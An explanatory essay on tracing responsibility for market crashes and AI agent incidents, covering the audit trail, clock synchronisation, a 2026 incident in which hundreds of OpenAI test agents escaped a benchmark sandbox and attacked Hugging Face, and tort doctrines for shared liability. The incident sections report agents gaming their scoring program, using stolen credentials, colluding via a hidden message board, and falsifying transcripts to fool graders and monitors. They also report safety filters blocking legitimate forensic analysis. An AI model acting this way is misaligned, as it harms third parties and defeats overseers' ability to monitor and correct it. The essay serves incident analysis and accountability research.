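The fall in sterling began just after midnight in London, when few people trade the currency. The BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) lists the hour as one of several contributing factors. Some traders had to sell sterling to protect options positions, and others had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Staff who knew less about which algorithms suited the conditions seem to have made the fall worse.

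Currencies have no central exchange, and data on the 2016 sterling crash were limited. The BIS study used anonymised trades from one currency platform and a futures exchange (FX Markets, *BIS finds sterling crash was due to 'confluence of factors'*). The platform normally handles only 5% to 10% of trading between sterling and the dollar (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018, *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*). The BIS report did not examine the conduct of individual banks or traders. According to the report, typing errors and market abuse could not be ruled out "given the incomplete data set" (quoted in The Irish Times, *What caused October's sterling flash crash?*, 2017), but little or no hard data supported either explanation.

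Noss and his co-authors, who worked at the Bank of England, used a model to estimate that the sell orders they could see should have lowered the price by between 1.03% and 2.87%. Sterling lost 1.8% in the first 15 seconds, which fits that estimate and is consistent with one large order arriving. Most of the total fall remains unexplained. Dealers may have withdrawn, and an automatic pause in sterling futures may have left them without a price they relied on. Orders on other platforms could also account for some of the gap.

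The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) later analysed about 30,000 trades in currency derivatives, contracts whose value depends on an exchange rate. It found that dealers had cut their trading from a normal £32 million a second to £0.2 million. This explained much of how the crash spread, but the FCA still could not say precisely how it started.

Investigators named no single cause in 2014 because they looked for an outsized order in the main markets and did not find one. They named none in 2016 either, because they could not look everywhere such an order might have been.

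### The Citigroup order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created an order worth $444 billion.

Several safeguards then failed together. A field that should have shown the order's true value depended on a price feed that was down. The software substituted a price of −1, so the field read −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. A warning window contained 711 messages but displayed only the first 18, and the trader, without scrolling through the list, overrode every message that could be overridden. Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. An algorithm that was set to spread sales over the day started selling the other $189 billion in small pieces.

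While the algorithm sold, the staff responsible for monitoring such orders called other trading desks and checked the newswires to find out why the market was falling. They did not connect the fall with their own bank. The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07, when a risk screen showed a position that made no sense, and cancelled the order three minutes later. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares.

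The FCA could follow the order through every step because each one took place inside one firm. It concluded that a limit on the total value of a basket of shares, which Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013, would have stopped the order completely. This is a but-for finding about the order, though the notice contains no similar finding about the fall in prices and no estimate of what the market would have done without the sales. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million for its weak controls, and the PRA, Britain's banking supervisor, added £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024).

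The sales very probably contributed to the fall, given their size and timing. But the case looks clearer than the other two partly because the FCA had an easier question to answer. The bank's records also showed that the trader had intended to sell $58 million, so the order could be judged against that intention. In 2014, as far as the investigators could tell, the firms had sent the orders they meant to send, so no single order stood out as a mistake.

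Even here, where the harm had a single source, several causes formed the chain: the typing error, the missing price, the overridden warnings and the absent limit. All four belonged to one principal, Citigroup, so the regulators could hold it answerable without dividing the blame.

### Linking orders across venues

The best-known attempt to improve such records is the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC proposed weeks after the 2010 crash. It collects every order for US-listed shares and options. Suppose a customer's order goes to a broker, who passes it to a second broker, who splits it between two exchanges. Both brokers and both exchanges report their own steps, and the system joins the reports into one history. A customer code then links that history to the customer's other orders, including those placed through other brokers.

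Regulators can join the reports only because they contain matching information. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) cites its earlier finding that regulators may be unable to link two sources accurately if they have no "key fields" in common, or if those fields are too coarse. One such field is an order number that both brokers report. If the second broker assigns a new number and doesn't record the old one, an investigator has to match the orders by size and time, and may match them incorrectly.

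European rules go further in identifying who or what made a decision. When MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, took effect in January 2018, firms had to report which person or algorithm within the firm was responsible for an investment decision, and which was responsible for carrying out the trade. A firm has to give each algorithm its own code and use it consistently. In the Citigroup case, such a code would have identified the algorithm that sold the shares, but that algorithm worked as the bank expected, and the mistake was in the order it received.

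Both systems also leave out some markets. The US audit trail excludes futures, so it would have recorded only part of the 2010 crash, and it covers none of the markets in the table. MiFID II does not cover the ordinary buying and selling of currencies, where the fall in sterling began.

### Why the clocks matter

Joined records still have to be in the right order. Suppose firm A sells shares on one exchange, and firm B's program reacts by selling on another 5 milliseconds later, about the typical lag between Treasury securities and Treasury futures prices in 2014. If A's clock is 40 milliseconds fast and B's is 30 milliseconds slow, the records will show B selling first.

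| Event | True time | Clock error | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sells | 10:00:00.000 | +40 ms | 10:00:00.040 |
| B reacts and sells | 10:00:00.005 | −30 ms | 09:59:59.975 |

According to the firms' records, B sold 65 milliseconds before A. An investigator who trusted these records would conclude that B could not have been reacting to A, and might suspect that A was reacting to B.

The recorded gap is the true gap plus the difference between the two clock errors:

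5 + (−30 − 40) = −65 milliseconds.

If each clock can be wrong by up to e in either direction, that difference can be as large as 2e. The recorded order is therefore certain only when the recorded gap is larger than 2e. US rules that the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most business clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Both clocks in the example would meet this limit, but events less than 100 milliseconds apart could still appear in the wrong order. The limit would be one second for clocks used only for manual orders and for allocating trades.

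The European clock rules of 2018 were stricter for high-frequency traders, whose clocks had to be within 100 microseconds of official time. At that precision, the order of two events is reliable if their recorded times are more than 0.2 milliseconds apart, so an investigator could put A and B in the right order. Even this would not have settled everything in 2016, when, as *Anatomy of flash events* (Sinclair, 2019) found, sterling began to fall on several platforms within microseconds of one another. The correct order would also show only that A could have influenced B.

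### Fourteen years and several lawsuits

The SEC ordered the exchanges to plan the audit trail in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges reported it complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash that prompted it.

By then it cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after several rounds of cuts, is about $156 million. Much of the difference comes from the amount of data. The plan's estimate was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

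In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 plan for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail but left the system in place (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The plan let exchanges pass the whole cost to brokers, and the law firm Katten reports that the court also faulted the SEC for relying on an outdated economic analysis. The SEC has since approved a two-year replacement that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange or other regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, is suing the system's operator. It also asked the SEC for the return of $119 million in fees, and in February 2026 the SEC declined to stop the operator from spending money collected under the old plan (Law360,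 *Citadel Securities LLC v. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC*, 2026).

Privacy objections have reduced the personal information in the system. A database of every investor's trades would be valuable to thieves, and critics also object to the government holding it. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges leave out individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. An order in January 2026 made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete such details from old records and leave out the names of companies and foreign investors. An investigator can still follow one customer's orders across the market, but has to get the customer's name elsewhere, for example through an older system for requesting trading records from brokers.

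In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail and paying for it with money from Congress. The SEC would rescind the rule that created the current system, and brokers and exchanges would report largely the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chose. SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, supports the proposal in Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final rule.

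### What AI agents could borrow

The audit trail's shared fields apply most directly to AI agents. If every agent that handles a request keeps the number the first agent assigned to that request, an investigator can join the logs of several companies without guessing which entries match. A code can identify the principal, as it does for customers in the audit trail. Codes for algorithms would be less informative than they are in finance, because a trading program follows fixed rules, while copies of one AI agent can behave differently.

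Synchronizing clocks closely enough to order events may be easier for agents than for traders. An agent that calls a language model usually takes a second or more per step, so clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds would put most steps in the right order. An agent's reply can also cite the message it answers, which establishes their order without a clock.

A body with the authority to combine the records is much harder to set up for AI agents. The SEC could order every US stock exchange to take part, and the work still took more than a decade. Suppose an agent reads an email held by a company in one country, pays through a bank in a second and posts on a forum in a third. No regulator has authority over all three, and the companies may have no agreement to share records.

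Pooling the contents of agents' messages would also probably provoke stronger objections than collecting investors' birth years did, because agents exchange free text instead of prices and quantities. Pooling only identifiers, times and hashes would be less intrusive, and would resemble the audit trail in its current form, with the names removed.

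## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were traced

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI had to trace an attack without a shared audit trail or a regulator to combine their records. AI agents run by OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI systems exploit software flaws, and they had left the test environment without permission. At first, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, and OpenAI did not know that they had attacked anyone.

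### Matching the two companies' evidence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the company cut off the attackers. It reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was behind them. It might have been a vendor's model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open model without such safeguards, in which case there might be no vendor's logs to search.

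Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and none of the login details in the log left the company.

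OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. That date comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises an earlier timeline that puts the message on 16 July.

On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym test but had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. The attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July, and the activity behind the alert was not part of it. If the agents had stopped then, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover what they had done.

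OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to the agents on 20 July. The agents had used a leaked login to store files in someone's account at an outside storage service. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its own investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of an internal OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

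The hostname is the strongest of the three matches, because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research. The agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, and if the two that matched were among them, another attacker could have found them too. Another attacker could also have found the login to the storage account, which had leaked. All three matching by chance would be a remarkable coincidence. The credentials worked much like the canaries described earlier, except that nobody had planted them and OpenAI found them only because of an unrelated alert.

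For several days, the public knew that AI agents had carried out a serious attack but not whose agents they were. Schneier (2026) remarks in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A wrong guess during those days about whose agents they were could have caused further harm.

### What the victim could reconstruct

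Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. In the summary that Schneier quotes, the company says it recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the actions were on 11 July, the day the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems.

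Much of this evidence came from a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was renting. The agents had taken over the sandbox and ran the attack from there. While shutting the attack down, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox. It then matched the commands in them with its own platform's records and used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the material the agents had encrypted. A victim can't count on getting an attacker's logs, and the total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

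The commands gave some evidence of intent. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, and that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud systems with a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That seems fair, although a careful intruder might use the same setting to find out what it could destroy.

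Hugging Face's summary describes the attacker as "the agent", but OpenAI's records later showed that there had been hundreds of agents. They were probably hard to tell apart from outside because they shared a launch point, tools and stolen logins.

The timeline also needed correcting. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face changed what it had said about third parties on 30 July. The software on the rented sandbox was labelled CyberGym, the name of a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. Hugging Face clarified that an unknown third party had set up and labelled the software, which had a feature the real CyberGym lacks. ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test either, and Modal said that its platform had not been breached. Without the correction, a reader might have blamed researchers whose only connection with the attack was the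 name of their benchmark.

### From one attacker to 700 agents

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and was working for METR under contract. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

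OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, which became a message board. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, so they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort.

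To test how well they could trace messages, the investigators picked 100 at random, excluding files. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six only to the responsible agent. They could not trace the remaining message.

They could not have done this with the records they received first. For their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. This set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. While working with it, the investigators mistook "PHASEONE", the name of an agent, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. Choosing the transcripts that look most incriminating leaves out much of what other agents were telling the agents in those transcripts.

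With the fuller set, the investigators could follow the attack from one agent to the next. The agents gave themselves the names in the table, and the times are approximate.

| Time (UTC) | Agent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | PHASEONE10841 | opened the main message board |
| 9 July, after 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | asked whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face |
| 10 July, 09:40 | 38148c | found working credentials online and posted them |
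| 11 July, 04:40 | 38148c | got a Hugging Face server to release private data |
| 11 July, soon after | CURRENT | repeated this and posted the method |
| 11 July, soon after | MARB051 | posted an alert and set up a place to organise the work |
| 11 July, 16:00 | JAN183411 | ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server, then began coordinating others |

The investigators conclude that another agent "was not a primary coordinator of the attack", though it could easily be mistaken for one. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841, took over its research on 9 July, and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues found that nine agents in a random sample of 30 had at some point received work that traced back to it. (Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.) But most of its assignments concerned ways to fool the scoring program. It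 gave out some tasks related to the attack once the attack was under way, then seemed to stop pursuing it. JAN183411 and an agent called LILY were among the agents that divided up the work at Hugging Face.

Orders also do not explain why most agents joined. The investigators had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning during the busiest hour for joining, and an agent could have more than one. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 25 mentioned direct assignments or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

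That complicates Hugging Face's inference that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The labels suggest that the scoring program was the main aim for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or other agents' transcripts for only about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate. Still, Hugging Face could see only what the agents took, while the transcripts also showed the agents' stated reasons for wanting it.

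### Would the attack have happened without a given agent?

The table shows which agents acted first, but those agents were not necessarily needed for the attack. PHASEONE10841 opened the board that the attackers used, but other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. The strongest candidate for a but-for cause is probably 38148c, which supplied both the credentials and the first way to get private data. However, other agents were also looking for credentials, and several could repeat its method once they had seen it. With hundreds of similar agents at work, another might well have done the same a little later. This resembles the backup case from the theory of causation, in which one agent acts but another would have acted if the first had not.

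The loss of the main coordinators provides a rough test of how much the attack depended on them. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, for reasons the investigators could not establish. By early that day, the eleven agents that an AI analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators were all gone. Activity fell sharply, but many ordinary participants had also stopped, so the fall does not show how much the coordinators had contributed. The attack continued until Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, which shows that it could continue without those coordinators at that stage.

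A replay with one agent removed would be better evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI could run one, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. By the standard of Sardianos and colleagues, the lack of a replay rules out a causal claim about any single agent.

OpenAI instead attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells to the public, played a smaller part. Wijk and colleagues likewise estimate that about 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on the research model and about 5% on Sol.

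The 5% still matters to anyone who uses Sol. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent ran commands on a Hugging Face server, and another used a credential from the message board to read protected data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards that are in the version its customers use. These agents may not have been necessary for the attack, but each did something that would have counted as an intrusion if it had acted alone.

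Naming the model also does not explain why hundreds of its copies behaved this way. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI had set the task, other agents had given the example, and this agent decided to go along. It had a choice, since at least one other agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

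OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks helped to cause the trouble. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also ran new trials with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, and found that models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could drop by a factor of more than 100. Because OpenAI changed the conditions deliberately, these trials are better evidence of a cause than the message board counts. However, they concern the general tendency and do not show what would have happened in July.

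The same report traces some of the behaviour to training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly shared information through channels they were not supposed to use. OpenAI also found cases where the training process had rewarded cheating. These findings implicate the principal, because OpenAI designed the training.

OpenAI also had chances to stop the agents earlier. On 27 June its responders investigated an alert and linked it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed some weaknesses, and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in its report that some of these signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that the monitoring it has since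 introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The clearest but-for claim anyone has made about the incident concerns a missing safeguard rather than an agent. It is easier to believe than a claim about a single agent, such as 38148c or JAN183411, because removing one agent would have left hundreds of possible substitutes, while stopping the test would have stopped them all. Because every agent had the same principal, an overseer can treat them as a unit and avoid the problem of overdetermination.

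### Records that the agents had touched

Account records were little help in telling the agents apart. Until early July, OpenAI deliberately gave many tests the same login for the software store. At Hugging Face, the agents used other people's credentials, which agents had posted on the board for anyone to take. (OpenAI counts 14 credentials in the batch that 38148c found, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.) A Hugging Face log entry could therefore show whose login an agent had used, but that person was another victim, and any of several hundred agents could have used the login.

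The names on the message board were not secure either, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent posted that it had accidentally impersonated another, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, well under 1% of the messages on the board. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. The investigators trusted the names only after they could compare them with the transcripts.

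But the transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents expected the scoring program to read the transcripts, so they worked out how to make them show a different command from the one that ran. In one test the visible command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All of these were small, obvious experiments. They could not rule out subtler ones, and their search missed at least one case they already knew of, so the real share is probably higher.

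A tamper-evident log would not have prevented this, because the entries were false when they were written. In its report, OpenAI says no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. OpenAI may keep a deeper record, but it does not mention one. The two reports came out on the same day, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, so neither addresses the conflict.

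Some activity was also missing from the records, because agents' computing environments sometimes reset and wiped recent entries, and some transcripts broke off early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. Individual actions had no times attached, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a test on entries with known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the correct time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These estimates are accurate enough to date the stages of the attack, but not always to show which of two agents had an idea first. For example, three agents seem to have falsified results before the agent whose method caught on, but the investigators note that the estimated times may be wrong.

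### Investigators that were also AI systems

The investigators could not read all this material in six days because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth about $400,000.

These analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code under a harmless-sounding description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested the first might have made it sound too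 serious, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

Sol had an obvious conflict of interest because it was one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues say they noticed no lies but might have missed some. The main counts seem fairly reliable because several rest on simple text searches or checks against OpenAI's own data. The findings about the agents' motives are much less certain because they depend on an AI system's judgement of reasoning that people found hard to follow.

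Safety filters interfered with the investigators' analysis of attack material, as they had with Hugging Face's. OpenAI gave the investigators a version of Sol without the filters, but Hugging Face had no such arrangement with any vendor and had to find a model it could run itself.

### Terms set by the company under investigation

OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. OpenAI had asked for one of these, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The company could remove any non-public information from the report. If a removal affected the investigators' conclusions and the two sides could not agree on how to describe it, the investigators could say so. The investigators accepted no payment apart from the computing credits.

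The excluded subjects seriously limit attribution. They include how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how OpenAI ran its own investigation, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Message boards had been appearing since May, and agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the chosen dates. An investigation on these terms could show much of what each agent did, but much less about whether decisions at OpenAI had caused the harm, so readers depend mostly on OpenAI's own account for that.

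Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" in drafting the report and negotiating removals. They still stand by their conclusions, and argue that OpenAI's openness set a good precedent.

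Their position has some merit. OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, and on the last of those visits they obtained nearly complete records and discovered the falsified entries. A company that refused to cooperate could have kept all of this hidden. But they depended heavily on OpenAI's goodwill, and a regulator with the power to demand records would not have had to consider whether its findings might keep it from being invited back.

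### One principal, and a case with less to go on

The July incident was large, but it was easier to trace than it might have been because the agents had one principal, OpenAI, which was also their operator and vendor. Once OpenAI recognised the attack as its own, it had the transcripts, the message board and the authority to search both. If the 700 agents had instead belonged to 700 customers of several vendors, each vendor would have had only its own customers' transcripts, and the message board might have been on somebody else's server. The investigators could not have traced 93 messages out of 100 to an exact action without the cooperation of all those companies. They would also have faced hundreds of principals with reasons to blame one another.

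The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer in February had a single operator too, but no company held a complete record of its model calls. Tracing it depended on the operator choosing to come forward, and even then the operator stayed anonymous. A single principal makes tracing much easier only if someone also holds the records and is willing to search them.

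## Assigning responsibility when no single cause can be proved

An investigator can report that no cause was found, but a court must still decide whether anyone pays the injured person. In an ordinary civil case, the person who sues must show that a particular defendant probably caused the harm. If two defendants are equally likely to have caused it, the probability that each one did is only 50%, and both could escape liability. Two California decisions show how judges have dealt with this problem.

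### Two careless hunters

On 20 November 1945, Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men. Both fired shotguns at a bird, in his direction, from 75 yards away. One pellet hit Summers in the eye and another in the lip. The eye injury mattered most to the damages. The pellet that caused it must have come from one of the two guns, but nobody could tell which.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld a judgment against two hunters who had both been careless towards Summers. If Summers had to prove which hunter had injured him, he might get nothing from either. The court therefore moved the burden of proof to the hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can". Each was liable for the whole loss, and the two could work out between themselves how to divide it. Lawyers call this alternative liability.

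The overloaded service differs from the eye injury because only one hunter caused the injury, whereas all three agents contributed to the overload and none was necessary for it. The judges also quoted a rule that fits the overload better, from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US case law. If a careless act and some other force were each enough to cause a harm, a jury may treat the careless act as a substantial factor in it. That rule would fit two agents that each sent 80 requests a second to a service that can handle 70. It does not literally cover three agents that sent 40 each, because none of them was enough alone.

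### Dividing damages by market share

Summers sued the only two people who could have shot him, but Judith Sindell faced about 200 possible defendants. Her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell alleged that it had given her a tumour. A generation later, nobody could establish which company had made the DES her mother took.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let Sindell's case go ahead by four votes to three. The majority did not simply apply the rule from the hunting case, because the five companies before the court might all have been innocent. Instead, it required Sindell to sue the makers of a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would then pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took. One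 company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

The same method could apply to AI agents. Suppose companies X, Y and Z run copies of the same shopping agent, and all carelessly ignore a warning about a flaw in it. One of the agents wipes a shop's order records, costing the shop $90,000. The agents share a login, so nobody can tell whose agent did it. The table divides the damages by each company's share of the agents' sessions at the shop.

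| Company | Share of sessions | Damages by share | If Y proves its agents were offline | If Z's agents were ten times as likely to wipe records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | $45,000 | $64,286 | $16,071 |
| Y | 30% | $27,000 | $0 | $9,643 |
| Z | 20% | $18,000 | $25,714 | $64,286 |

The fourth column assumes that the court recalculates the shares of the remaining companies. If Z cannot be found, X and Y pay their $72,000 and the shop bears the other $18,000. Under the rule from the hunting case, the shop could instead collect all $90,000 from X.

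The analogy with DES is weakest when it comes to measuring each company's share of the risk. Every company made DES to the same formula, so sales were a fair measure of risk. But two copies of an agent can have different instructions, tools and permissions, so a company with few sessions may have created most of the danger. Estimating each company's risk would require much of the evidence that was missing in the first place.

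The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay for an injury it probably had nothing to do with. In the example, Y pays $27,000 despite a 70% chance that another company's agent was responsible. The majority answered that, overall, each maker would pay for roughly the harm its own product had caused. That answer is reasonable for a drug that injured hundreds or thousands of women, because the errors tend to cancel out, but it is much weaker if only one shop ever loses its records.

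Both decisions also concern defendants who had done something wrong, or allegedly had, so an operator who took every reasonable precaution is not in the hunters' position. In an open environment, where nobody knows how many agents were active or who ran them, a court could not work out whether the defendants made up a substantial share.

### Doctrines for harms by AI agents

Legal scholars have proposed applying several existing doctrines to these cases. An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, and a court could treat a principal and its AI agent the same way. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that a principal can itself be at fault for choosing an unsuitable agent or supervising it badly. They expect courts to treat an agent's bad choice of further agents as a failure of supervision.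 The principal owes more supervision when the risk is higher, so an agent that orders building materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, assigns less responsibility to the principal. Someone who hires an independent contractor sets the goal and is generally not responsible for the contractor's methods. Yao sees a similar relationship when a user gives an agent a broad task. In one reported case, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept. Yao would first consider the responsibility of whoever built or deployed an agent that could make such a commitment without asking.

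The two analyses differ mainly because Gabison and Xian assume that the principal has enough control to count as an employer. If liability depends on control, a principal can reduce its liability by giving vaguer instructions, which seems a poor incentive. Holding principals liable for bad selection and supervision would remove some of that advantage.

Section 876 of the Restatement covers people who act together. They share liability if they follow a common plan, or if one knowingly gives substantial help or encouragement to another's wrongdoing. Someone who substantially helps to bring about a harmful result is also liable if their own conduct breached a duty to the victim. Suppose three companies agree to bring down a rival's service by sending 40 requests a second each. Each would be liable for the result, even though none passes the but-for test. Courts can use the section against the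 laundering that the synergy residual is meant to detect, but they need evidence of a plan or of knowledge. In the DES case, the Supreme Court of California refused to find joint action among companies that had merely relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. Courts would probably also refuse to find it among strangers whose agents behave alike because they use the same model.

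Strict product liability does not depend on how careful anyone was. The victim can sue any company in the supply chain, but has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Yao would apply it to developers when an agent abandons its user's goal for one of its own. Gabison and Xian note that US courts still decide case by case whether software is a product or a service. The doctrine is also a poor fit for harm from an interaction. For example, neither bookseller's pricing program was obviously defective.

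*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using a causal graph as evidence under any of these doctrines. Its nodes are people, companies and AI agents. Each arrow has a label for the type of influence and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. The weight depends on what goal the action gave the agent, how foreseeable the harm was, and how good the safeguards were.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy protected material. The developer's internal tests had predicted this, and the safeguards were easy to get around, so the graph has a heavy arrow from the developer and a light one from the user. If the user had told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, both arrows would be heavy. The graph makes an argument about fault easier to examine, but its weights are judgements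 about legal significance. It cannot substitute for a replay because the weights do not show whether the harm would have happened without a given party.

### When delegation crosses companies

Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website in 2026, argues that these doctrines fail when agents from different companies delegate to one another. Suppose company X's agent hires company Y's, which calls company Z's, and the combination causes harm. Product liability has rules for makers of components, but they are designed for components that someone chose in advance, whereas X's agent chose Y's while running. An employer's liability depends on having authorised the work, and X may not even know that Z's agent took part. A court could hold the three companies jointly responsible, but it has no basis for dividing the fault without a record of what passed between the agents.

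Yao replies that the law already has the concepts it needs, and that courts mainly need to find the step at which the agent departed from what its user had authorised. If the company that controlled the logging kept poor records, a court can assume that full records would have counted against it, or make it disprove its responsibility. Gabison and Xian point out that when courts cannot separate the causes, they tend to hold each party liable for the full harm. *Summers* supports them, since the victim did not have to show what each party had contributed.

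These replies work fairly well when evidence about cause is missing, but less well when a defendant is missing. Both hunters were in court, and the judges in the DES case treated that as the crucial difference between the two cases. Yao's four cases each involve a single agent or chatbot, not a chain that crosses several companies, and he accepts that delegation between agents will complicate the evidence. If Z is anonymous, an assumption against whoever kept bad logs can be applied only to X and Y.

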